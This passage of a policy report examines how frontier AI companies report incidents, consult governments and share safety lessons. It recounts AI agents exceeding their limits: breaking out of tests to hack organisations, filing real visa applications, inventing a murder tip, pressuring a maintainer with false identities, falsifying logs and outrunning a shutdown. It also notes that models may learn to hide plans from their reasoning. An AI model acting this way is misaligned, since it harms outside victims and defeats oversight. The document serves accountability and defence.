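A frontier model can harm people in countries whose governments have no part in decisions about it. Australia had no say over the tests that led to the break-in at its health portal. A company can't consult every government before every decision, and each new group with access adds another chance of theft or a leak. Governments may also disagree, or prevent the company from consulting others. The Fable 5 order barred every foreign national from the model, which on its face would have included British government testers.

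A company usually consults its home government first, because that government has the most power over it and can share intelligence about threats. But a company that consults only its home government leaves the interests of people in other countries to officials who don't answer to them. Also consulting at least one capable foreign testing body would reduce this problem, and the UK AI Security Institute's work on Fable 5 shows that this is practical. Other governments could see the testers' conclusions before release without getting the model. Testers can work through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the company's computers.

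A company should decide which governments get early access to a model by considering who is exposed to the risk and who can test the model competently. Offering access mainly to governments that buy its products or invest in it looks more like customer relations than consultation. The company should publish its rule for choosing before it has a particular model to release, so that it is harder to leave out a government likely to object.

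### Questions to put to a company

- Which decision was still open when you approached the government, and what would you have done if it had objected?
- On what dates did officials get the model, did your staff start using it, did partners get access and did you release it?
- Which version did officials test, had you removed its refusals, and how did it differ from the version you released?
- What did you change because of their findings? If you changed nothing, did they have no concerns, or did you disagree with them?
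- Did the findings reach the officials who have the power to stop a release, and had you agreed with them what would justify doing so?
- Which governments did you leave out, and did you have a rule for that before this model existed?
- What else were you asking the same government for at the time, such as contracts, export approvals or lighter regulation?
- Will you let the agencies confirm your answers in public?

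## Reporting incidents to authorities and those affected

A company reports an incident by telling an authority, or the people affected, that a particular harmful or unauthorised event has happened. Unlike consultation, reporting happens after something has gone wrong, so the recipients can only limit the damage and learn from it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments to prevent future harm. Incident reporting follows a specific event and usually runs one way, from a company to an authority that oversees it. Incident response begins as soon as the company identifies the event and aims to contain and repair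 the damage.

A company can be good at containing incidents and bad at reporting them, or the reverse. It might shut down a runaway agent within minutes and tell no one, or report the incident promptly while the agent is still running.

A company's reporting should be judged on how it informs both authorities and affected parties, because a hospital whose records an agent has copied needs to know at least as urgently as a regulator does. The Forum's definition of reporting covers only notice to authorities and treats contact with affected parties as part of the response.

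### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the NSA) issued voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It uses the term "super intelligence" because the Trump administration now calls all AI by that name. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach explicit or implicit limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

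A control incident originates with the AI system itself, whereas the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but an agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting a stranger.

Two of Anthropic's cases show why the agencies needed the new category. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and the model had not broken into anything.

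The other case is harder to classify. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields blank. According to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from filling in forms.

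The model therefore broke no explicit rule against sending a form, and its task was to act on web pages. It probably still breached an implicit limit, since no sensible operator would want it to invent evidence for a murder inquiry. Whether the breach was "significant" is debatable, because police software flagged the tip as spam and no investigator acted on it. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work and tell companies to set their own scores, so for now each company can decide what is significant.

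The definition also excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An executive at the security company Mitiga objects to this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The exclusion makes sense for an investigator, who needs to know whether the model or an outsider caused the trouble, but the owner of a damaged system needs the same prompt notice in either case.

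The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find an open route to the internet, but a monitor stops the run before the agent uses it. A breach that does no harm is still an incident. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer's refusal prevented harm, but this was still an incident because the agent had already gone beyond its task.

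### Keeping evidence and restarting

A company can report accurately only if it has kept the evidence. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what the agencies want companies to preserve:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the test environment, with its network logs
- time-stamped records of what the agent did, and of its written reasoning
- actions the agent attempted but the system rejected

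The records should be tamper-resistant, since METR found falsified passages in some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Humans should verify the key facts. If the company uses AI models to help, it should include one from a different model family than the agent's, because a closely related model may share the agent's faults. Investigators should also check whether similar agents did the same thing.

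Before restarting, the company should rebuild its systems from versions it knows are clean and repair or report the flaws the agent exploited. It should check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. It should then record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

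The replay would have been useful at OpenAI in July, when the company rebuilt the service its agents had taken over and then resumed hacking tests. It might have shown that the agents could still get out.

Incidents during training need extra care. If a company punishes a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning while still carrying it out. The agencies therefore ask for recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

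Under the guidance, companies should also notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach its target, and share timelines and transcripts with those affected. They should meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. The Mitiga executive complains that the document addresses developers and not victims. He is right that it gives potential victims little help preparing, but its advice on notification would have helped victims if companies had followed it in the summer.

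### What the law makes reportable

| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure | From 2 days for infrastructure to 15 days for damage to health or property, with 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

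California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, and the EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still be on time.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authority, and this leads to death or injury
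- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

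California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This is unsurprising given the law's wording. The attack injured nobody, and no published account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. Agents did falsify some records, and the test measured hacking, not deception. But the state would also have had to find that their deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a company could easily argue that it didn't.

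The EU Code fits the event better because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. OpenAI notified EU authorities. It linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the five-day period applied, the first report was due by 25 July. An assessor should compare that date with the date of the notice.

Neither the false tip nor the visa applications would have met California's threshold, and the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal probably wouldn't have either. Reports under these rules also go to authorities, so an organisation whose website or server an agent entered has to rely on other laws, such as those on data breaches, or on the company's goodwill to find out.

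### How long the companies took

The delay between an incident and the notice of it is the time the company takes to detect the event, confirm what happened and tell someone.

Detection time mainly reflects a company's monitoring, and confirmation time reflects the quality of its records and investigators. Notice time, which runs from confirmation to the first message, is the best measure of candour because the company already knows what happened and only has to report it.

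| Case | Event | Detection | Notice | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | By 9 October | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI's monitoring missed the Medicare breach, which gave an agent access to both public and non-public files. The Straits Times reports that the company found the breach only during a review of old records, which began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered 50 petabytes of data, and AI systems flagged material for people to check.

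Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has identified an incident. Either OpenAI needed most of the 10 to 40 days to become confident, or it was already confident in August and delayed the notification. An assessor should ask for the date of confirmation to establish which happened. Lehane conceded that OpenAI should have been much faster. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

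Anthropic's delay over the police tip was almost as long, at 81 days, but it had a different cause. According to the police account in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company found the tip on 28 September and told the department nine days later. It spent some of those nine days on confirmation, so the notice time was shorter still. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly nine-tenths of that delay was a failure of monitoring. On the police's dates, Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of the delay, contrary to the claim in TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* that the company concealed it for more than two months.

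The visa case lacks the dates needed for a similar calculation. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that, according to a State Department official, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Either Anthropic missed the first application, or it noticed the first and failed to prevent the others. The second would be much worse, and only the date of detection can rule it out.

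Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model caused in May, according to TechRadar.

Such figures can mislead anyone who compares companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both found old incidents by searching their records, which inevitably turns up long delays. Incidents that begin after a company improves its monitoring are therefore a fairer test than those it finds in its archives. Anthropic has promised to report new cases as it finds them, which will make this test possible.

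### Early notice or accurate notice

On 13 October Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his government and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert Singaporean organisations once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once, and that OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a deadline.

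Reporting too soon has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if the form is written as if the company has already found the root cause or assessed the full impact. An agent's logs may also be ambiguous, and a company that contacts a hundred organisations about possible break-ins will worry some of them needlessly.

People affected by an incident can protect themselves before the root cause is known. An early notice could be as short as this invented one: "On 18 June an agent we were testing sent requests to your server. We do not yet know what it obtained. Please keep your logs and call this number." The recipient can then change passwords and save records that it would otherwise delete after a few weeks. If the notice comes two months later, those records, the only evidence from outside the company, may already be gone.

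Companies should report in stages, as the EU Code already requires, with a first report followed by updates and a final one. How certain a company needs to be can also depend on who receives the report. A private warning to a possible victim does little harm if it proves mistaken, so reasonable suspicion should be enough. Before naming a victim publicly, the company should usually check the facts and ask the victim. OpenAI already lets organisations in its review choose whether to be named.

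"Once we are confident" is therefore a poor rule for when to tell victims. It sets no limit on how long confirmation may take, and the company alone knows when it became confident. A fixed period that starts at first suspicion would be harder for the company to extend. A US Senate bill would also set a fixed period, giving large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

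### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September, before the false tip and the visa applications became public. It points out that the public had learned of the summer's incidents through independent research and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its proposals are easier to judge against the cases:

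1. *Make near misses reportable.* This is the most disputed proposal.
2. *Cover training, evaluation and internal use.* Both Anthropic cases happened in tests, and so did the attack on Hugging Face. A law that covered only released products would have missed them.
3. *Require independent investigations of serious events.* METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was voluntary and left out how OpenAI handled the warnings.
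4. *Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.* Philadelphia's police received an anonymous tip with nothing to connect it to Anthropic. Without attribution, only the developer can start the process.
5. *Specify what data developers must keep.* OpenAI could search for the Medicare breach because it still had the records.
6. *Try out safe harbours*, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences.
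7. *Require plans to fix failures*, check that companies carry them out, and pass the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near misses. It thinks voluntary channels suit minor events and early warnings better, because broad legal duties would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and make companies reluctant to share anything informally. Its members, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in making this argument. It is still partly right, because a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents gets a constant stream of mostly insignificant alerts.

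The events at OpenAI support GovAI's position. What OpenAI's internal team saw in late May injured nobody and fell far below California's threshold, so in that legal sense it was a near miss. If OpenAI had been required to report it, someone outside the company would have had about six weeks to ask why the tests were continuing. Voluntary channels existed, but they depend on the company recognising that an event matters, and the leaders handling the July outage had not done so.

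The number of serious cases also looks small enough for a regulator to read a short report on each. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true total is above 80. A reasonable compromise would require companies to report whenever an agent gets past a barrier meant to separate it from outside systems, whether or not it does any harm, and let them share lesser alerts voluntarily.

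Such reports would be more useful in a common format. Eurasia Review suggests recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, how the operator contained it, the evidence and the effects. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and to extend its general incident-response guidance to cover AI.

### Candour and legal liability

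The most useful incident reports also carry the most legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

The National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to appear in lawsuits and insurance forms, and the guidance to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. It recommends that, where appropriate, companies run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it can also keep an honest internal account of an incident from regulators and victims.

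A safe harbour could reduce the conflict if it protected companies for reporting an incident without excusing the conduct that caused it. A regulator might agree not to fine a company for a failure that it reported within three days, and courts might refuse to treat the report as an admission of fault. Victims could still claim compensation, using logs and witnesses to prove their case. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for careless testing just by reporting the failure. The company should also lose the protection if it leaves out something important or reports only after a journalist asks about the incident.

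Even without legal protection, a company has good reason to be candid about an incident, because other people may discover it first. Hugging Face, for example, announced its break-in before OpenAI had connected the break-in with its own agents. When an incident surfaces this way, people wonder what else the company has missed or kept quiet.

Concern about liability can explain why a company words a notice carefully, but it doesn't excuse failing to tell victims about an incident. Victims need to know what the agent accessed, when, and whether it might still have access, and a company can tell them this without admitting negligence.

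### What the White House has demanded

President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Khaleej Times reported that, within days of learning about Anthropic's incidents, the task force's leaders said that notifying those concerned and repairing the damage was "not optional". TRT Haber described this as the end of voluntary notification, and reported a warning that the task force would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs.

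The demand is weaker than it sounds. UA.News notes that the report of it named no way to check compliance and no penalty for breaking it. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said mandatory reporting was still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the process by which companies will flag incidents.

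Clayton was clearer that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, however autonomously the agent acted. He also said the task force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. That goes further than notifying them, and it is fair to ask of any developer whose agent has found a flaw in someone else's website.

Michael's process will have to specify when the reporting deadline starts to run. If it starts when an incident is confirmed, as in OpenAI's current practice, the company in the Medicare case could have met a one-day deadline. If it starts when staff or a monitor first flag the event, a company will have to report before it knows everything. A deadline that starts at detection still doesn't penalise a company for failing to look for incidents, so the government would also need minimum standards for monitoring, or inspectors who can check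 the logs.

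## Sharing safety lessons with rival developers

A safety lesson is knowledge that lets another developer avoid a failure. Companies use incident reports to inform an authority or a victim of what happened, but such a report does little for engineers at another company who are about to make the same mistake. A company shares safety lessons responsibly if it passes them on while they are still useful, including those that embarrass it.

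### What counts as a safety lesson

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) mentions an incident on 20 September in which an automatic shutdown failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If the company responsible had told its rivals, "We have strengthened our shutdown systems and take this very seriously," that would have been publicity, because it gives them nothing to do differently. A lesson might have read, "Our shutdown command travelled over a network the agent had overloaded. Put yours on a separate one, and test it while the network is busy." Both messages are invented, but a good test of real ones is whether rivals could act on them.

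Some exchanges help the recipient but mainly protect the sender's business. In 2026 American developers shared information about attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers to huge numbers of questions. Sharing this information may improve safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but a company would want to stop others copying its product even if the copy were harmless. An assessor should give a company much less credit for this than for sharing an account of its own failure.

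### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Rival developers share safety lessons mainly through an information-sharing agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, says that the Forum spent about a year settling the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. Before that, the Forum had tried simply alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published ways of getting past a model's safeguards, or when OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

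The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities*, such as jailbreaks, or material planted in training data to corrupt a model.
- *Threats*, such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a developer's systems.
- *Capabilities of concern*, such as a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, hack or act autonomously.

It also limits how recipients may use the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, every use must serve safety or security, and the permitted uses are detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, carrying out safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for misuse and finding flaws in their own systems.

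In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work in biology and hacking. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers.

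These results are plausible, but an outsider cannot check them. The Forum has not published the agreement's text, so it is unclear whether members must share anything, how soon they should do it, and what happens to a member that misuses what it receives. The progress report does not give the number of lessons shared or an example of a failure that one member avoided by learning from another. One of the six companies might have supplied nearly everything.

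A case from June 2026 shows why Forum membership alone is weak evidence of sharing. Amazon reportedly told the White House about its researchers' jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5, although both companies are members and jailbreaks are the first example in the Forum's first category. Amazon may also have told Anthropic, and it can be right to tell a government about a danger. But an assessor should ask both companies when Anthropic heard about the technique, and from whom.

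The Forum could answer much of this criticism without revealing anything dangerous. For each member, it could publish how many lessons the company sent, the typical delay between discovering a problem and sharing it, and how many changes other members made as a result.

### Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more open exchange. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

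A rival's tests are useful because a company tends to look for the faults it already knows about. Publishing the results also let outsiders see what each company had found, which the Forum's agreement does not do. But the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not catch harmful faults before release, and it did not cover either company's test environments or internal use.

Elon Musk has since proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. That would catch faults earlier, but it would also show a competitor an unfinished product and its approximate release date. An independent assessor can do most of the same testing with less commercial risk. Rivals' tests would be most useful as an addition to the assessor's, perhaps with each company giving its test materials to the assessor instead of receiving the other's model.

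### Why a company might keep a lesson to itself

Suppose six firms have each learned one lesson. A firm that shares its lesson loses 10 units through staff time, embarrassment and legal risk, while each of the other five gains 4, for a total of 20. If only one firm shares, it gets nothing in return for its loss. If all six share, each gains 20 from the others' lessons and loses 10 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 10.

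| Number of firms sharing | Result for each firm that shares | Result for each firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +4 |
| 2 | −6 | +8 |
| 3 | −2 | +12 |
| 4 | +2 | +16 |
| 5 | +6 | +20 |
| 6 | +10 | – |

Firms that share profit only when at least four of the six take part. Even then, each firm would do better by staying silent. If the other five share, the sixth gets 20 by staying silent and only 10 by sharing. This is the free-rider problem, and goodwill does not remove it, because a well-meaning firm that shares while the others stay silent loses money.

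One solution is to give lessons only to firms that contribute. The sixth firm then gets nothing if it stays out and 10 if it joins, so it joins. But nobody else knows what a firm has learned, so it can contribute a list of minor jailbreaks, which does it almost no harm, and withhold an incident in which its agents got onto the internet.

Shutting out free riders can also make accidents more likely. If a firm outside the group has an accident that a warning would have prevented, most of the victims will have had no part in the firm's decision not to share. Under a better rule, the group would send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve material that takes more work to produce, such as test sets and working defences, for contributors.

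Firms are also more likely to share if they lose less by doing so. If anonymity and legal protection reduced each firm's loss from 10 to 3, sharing would benefit each firm even if only two took part. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. Some governments are considering such protections. An Australian review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring them for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). However, the law firm notes that the government did not mention limits on how officials could use companies' disclosures when it announced plans for a frontier AI law the same day.

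The example leaves out a reason to share. An accident at one developer can bring investigations and stricter rules for all of them, so a firm may benefit when its rivals avoid accidents. If that benefit is worth more than 10, the firm should share even if nobody else does. Companies that say they fear a catastrophe anywhere in the industry ought to value this benefit highly. For an assessor, the strongest evidence is therefore a lesson the company shared to its own disadvantage, such as a candid account of its own mistake.

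### The breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had agents escape from tests in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) adds that the faulty tests went back to April and involved three models. One of them, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

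Much less is known about Google's breach in May, or about what happened at Meta. Fladgate lists Google and Meta among the developers that had confirmed containment failures by the end of September, but gives no date for Meta's and does not say whether an outside partner ran either company's tests. An assessor should ask for these facts first, because without them nobody can tell whether the companies made the same mistake.

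All of these companies belonged to the Forum throughout, so they had a channel for warning one another. Whether an earlier warning could have helped depends mostly on when Anthropic found out. If it knew in the spring, it could have sent its rivals a two-sentence warning: "Our agents reached the internet during a hacking test because we and our partner misunderstood the set-up. Try to reach the internet from inside yours before you start." If Google's fault was similar, that check, which takes a few minutes, might have prevented the breach in May.

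The same warning would probably not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they got out through unknown flaws that a simple check would have missed. But Anthropic's experience also showed that agents in a hacking test may attack real companies once they can reach them. OpenAI's on-call staff did not have that example when they let a suspicious run continue on 27 June, and they might well have stopped the run if they had.

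If Anthropic discovered the breaches only in July, it had nothing to share in April, and its failure was in monitoring. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic disclosed the breaches nine days after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, about when a careful rival would have been searching its own records. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the date it first noticed each breach.

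By 5 July, eleven days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken control of an internal service. If it had privately warned other developers then, they might have inspected their own tests sooner. The warning would have come too late to prevent breaches from April or May, but the victims could have learned of them earlier.

The Forum's agreement may not have helped much, because its published examples mostly concern people attacking models. They don't clearly cover a model attacking other people from a badly sealed test environment. Such a case might count as a "weakness" or fall under "model autonomy", but the Forum should list containment failures as a separate category so that an engineer in a hurry doesn't have to interpret a contract to find out.

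Outside testing partners could spread such lessons even faster. A partner that sets up tests for several developers may repeat a mistake at each of them, and it is also the first to know which ones to warn. Developers should therefore let their testing partners tell other clients about faults in a test set-up, without naming the developer where they found them.

### How aviation and nuclear power share near misses

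Chris Lehane of OpenAI has cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and publishes warnings and a searchable database. The aviation regulator pays for the system but doesn't see who reported what. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but these protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

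AI developers could copy two features of this system. The body that collects the reports is neither a competitor nor the regulator, and employees can report without their employer's approval. The Forum's channel has neither feature, as far as its public documents show. The engineers who noticed OpenAI's message board in May would have needed the company's approval to warn anyone through it. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, so a reporting system can handle a large volume. That matters because OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents by September, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites.

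American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It collects and analyses reports of events at its members' plants and sends the lessons to all members. It also inspects plants, and insurers take its ratings into account, so an operator that ignores a lesson may pay higher premiums. The operators accepted this partly because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten the whole industry.

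The comparison with aviation and nuclear power has limits. Airlines mostly fly the same few types of aircraft, so a fault found by one airline is likely to matter to all, and nuclear plants seldom compete over secret designs. AI developers build different systems and guard them closely. But the lessons from 2026 concern isolation, monitoring and shutdown, which vary much less between companies than the models do.

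### Sharing without leaking capabilities

A safety lesson can reveal how to do something dangerous or commercially valuable. A jailbreak that helps a rival repair its model also works against any model that has not yet been repaired. Lessons about capabilities of concern are riskier still. If a company tells its rivals that a certain kind of training made its model far better at hacking, it warns them but also shows them how to do the same.

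The Forum's limits on use reduce this problem but don't solve it, because researchers cannot forget what they have read. The permitted uses include creating training data to repair known safety gaps. A team that learns to make better training data this way may find the method useful elsewhere, and people outside the company could not easily tell if the team used it for other work.

In most cases the company can describe the behaviour, the conditions in which it appeared and the measure that stopped it without revealing how it trained the model. For example, it can tell rivals that its new model can find flaws in widely used isolation software and that they should add a second barrier, which is enough for them to protect their tests. If the withheld details are essential, the company can give them to a few named security engineers at each firm, as software companies already do with serious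 flaws.

This objection therefore justifies editing a lesson but seldom justifies withholding it. It hardly applies to the breaches, because telling a competitor, for example, that a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake reveals nothing about how to build a better model.

### What antitrust law allows

Companies sometimes suggest that competition law keeps them from cooperating on safety. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining each agreement's actual effects on competition.

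Sharing technical warnings carries little antitrust risk. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a lawyers' briefing on Mondaq, the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. The lawyers consider it a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports among AI developers.

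An agreement among competitors to delay their next models is different because it restricts what they offer, and a good motive may not make it legal. One member of a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the defence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that coordinated slowdowns raise significant issues under the Sherman Act and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover them.

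| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Send one another jailbreaks, or warnings about faulty test environments | Low |
| Test one another's models | Low if they share only safety results, higher if they reveal release plans |
| Agree on minimum safety standards | Moderate, and higher if the standards keep competitors out |
| Agree to slow development or delay releases | High |

The dispute in 2026 was mainly about the last row. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included a narrow antitrust waiver in his September proposal to slow development. Lehane replied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need one to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress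 and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use safety to keep others out. His predecessor Lina Khan and the former antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers with a specific concern to discuss it. Most of the Chamber's panel also rejected a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the two agencies were already revising their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors.

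A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The exemption would cover both safety lessons and information that companies share to defend their own products. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

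Guidance would still help reassure company lawyers. It cannot prevent a private lawsuit, but courts may find it persuasive. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. But the six members of the Forum have been sharing information about vulnerabilities since 2025 without an antitrust exemption, under rules their own lawyers helped write. A company that withheld a lesson about a faulty test environment in 2026 therefore has no good excuse in antitrust law.

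The worry about collusion is still reasonable. Another member of the Chamber's panel pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Developers can reduce the risk by keeping prices, customers and release dates out of these exchanges, having a lawyer attend, and letting smaller companies join on the same terms. Each company should also decide for itself how to act on a lesson. Several developers may separately stop running a type of test after hearing that it is dangerous, but they need legal advice if they agree with one another to postpone their next models.

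### The proposed standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed creating a body that would do more than exchange information. The idea came from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He proposed an industry-funded organisation that would test advanced models before release under government oversight. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under a public agency's supervision.

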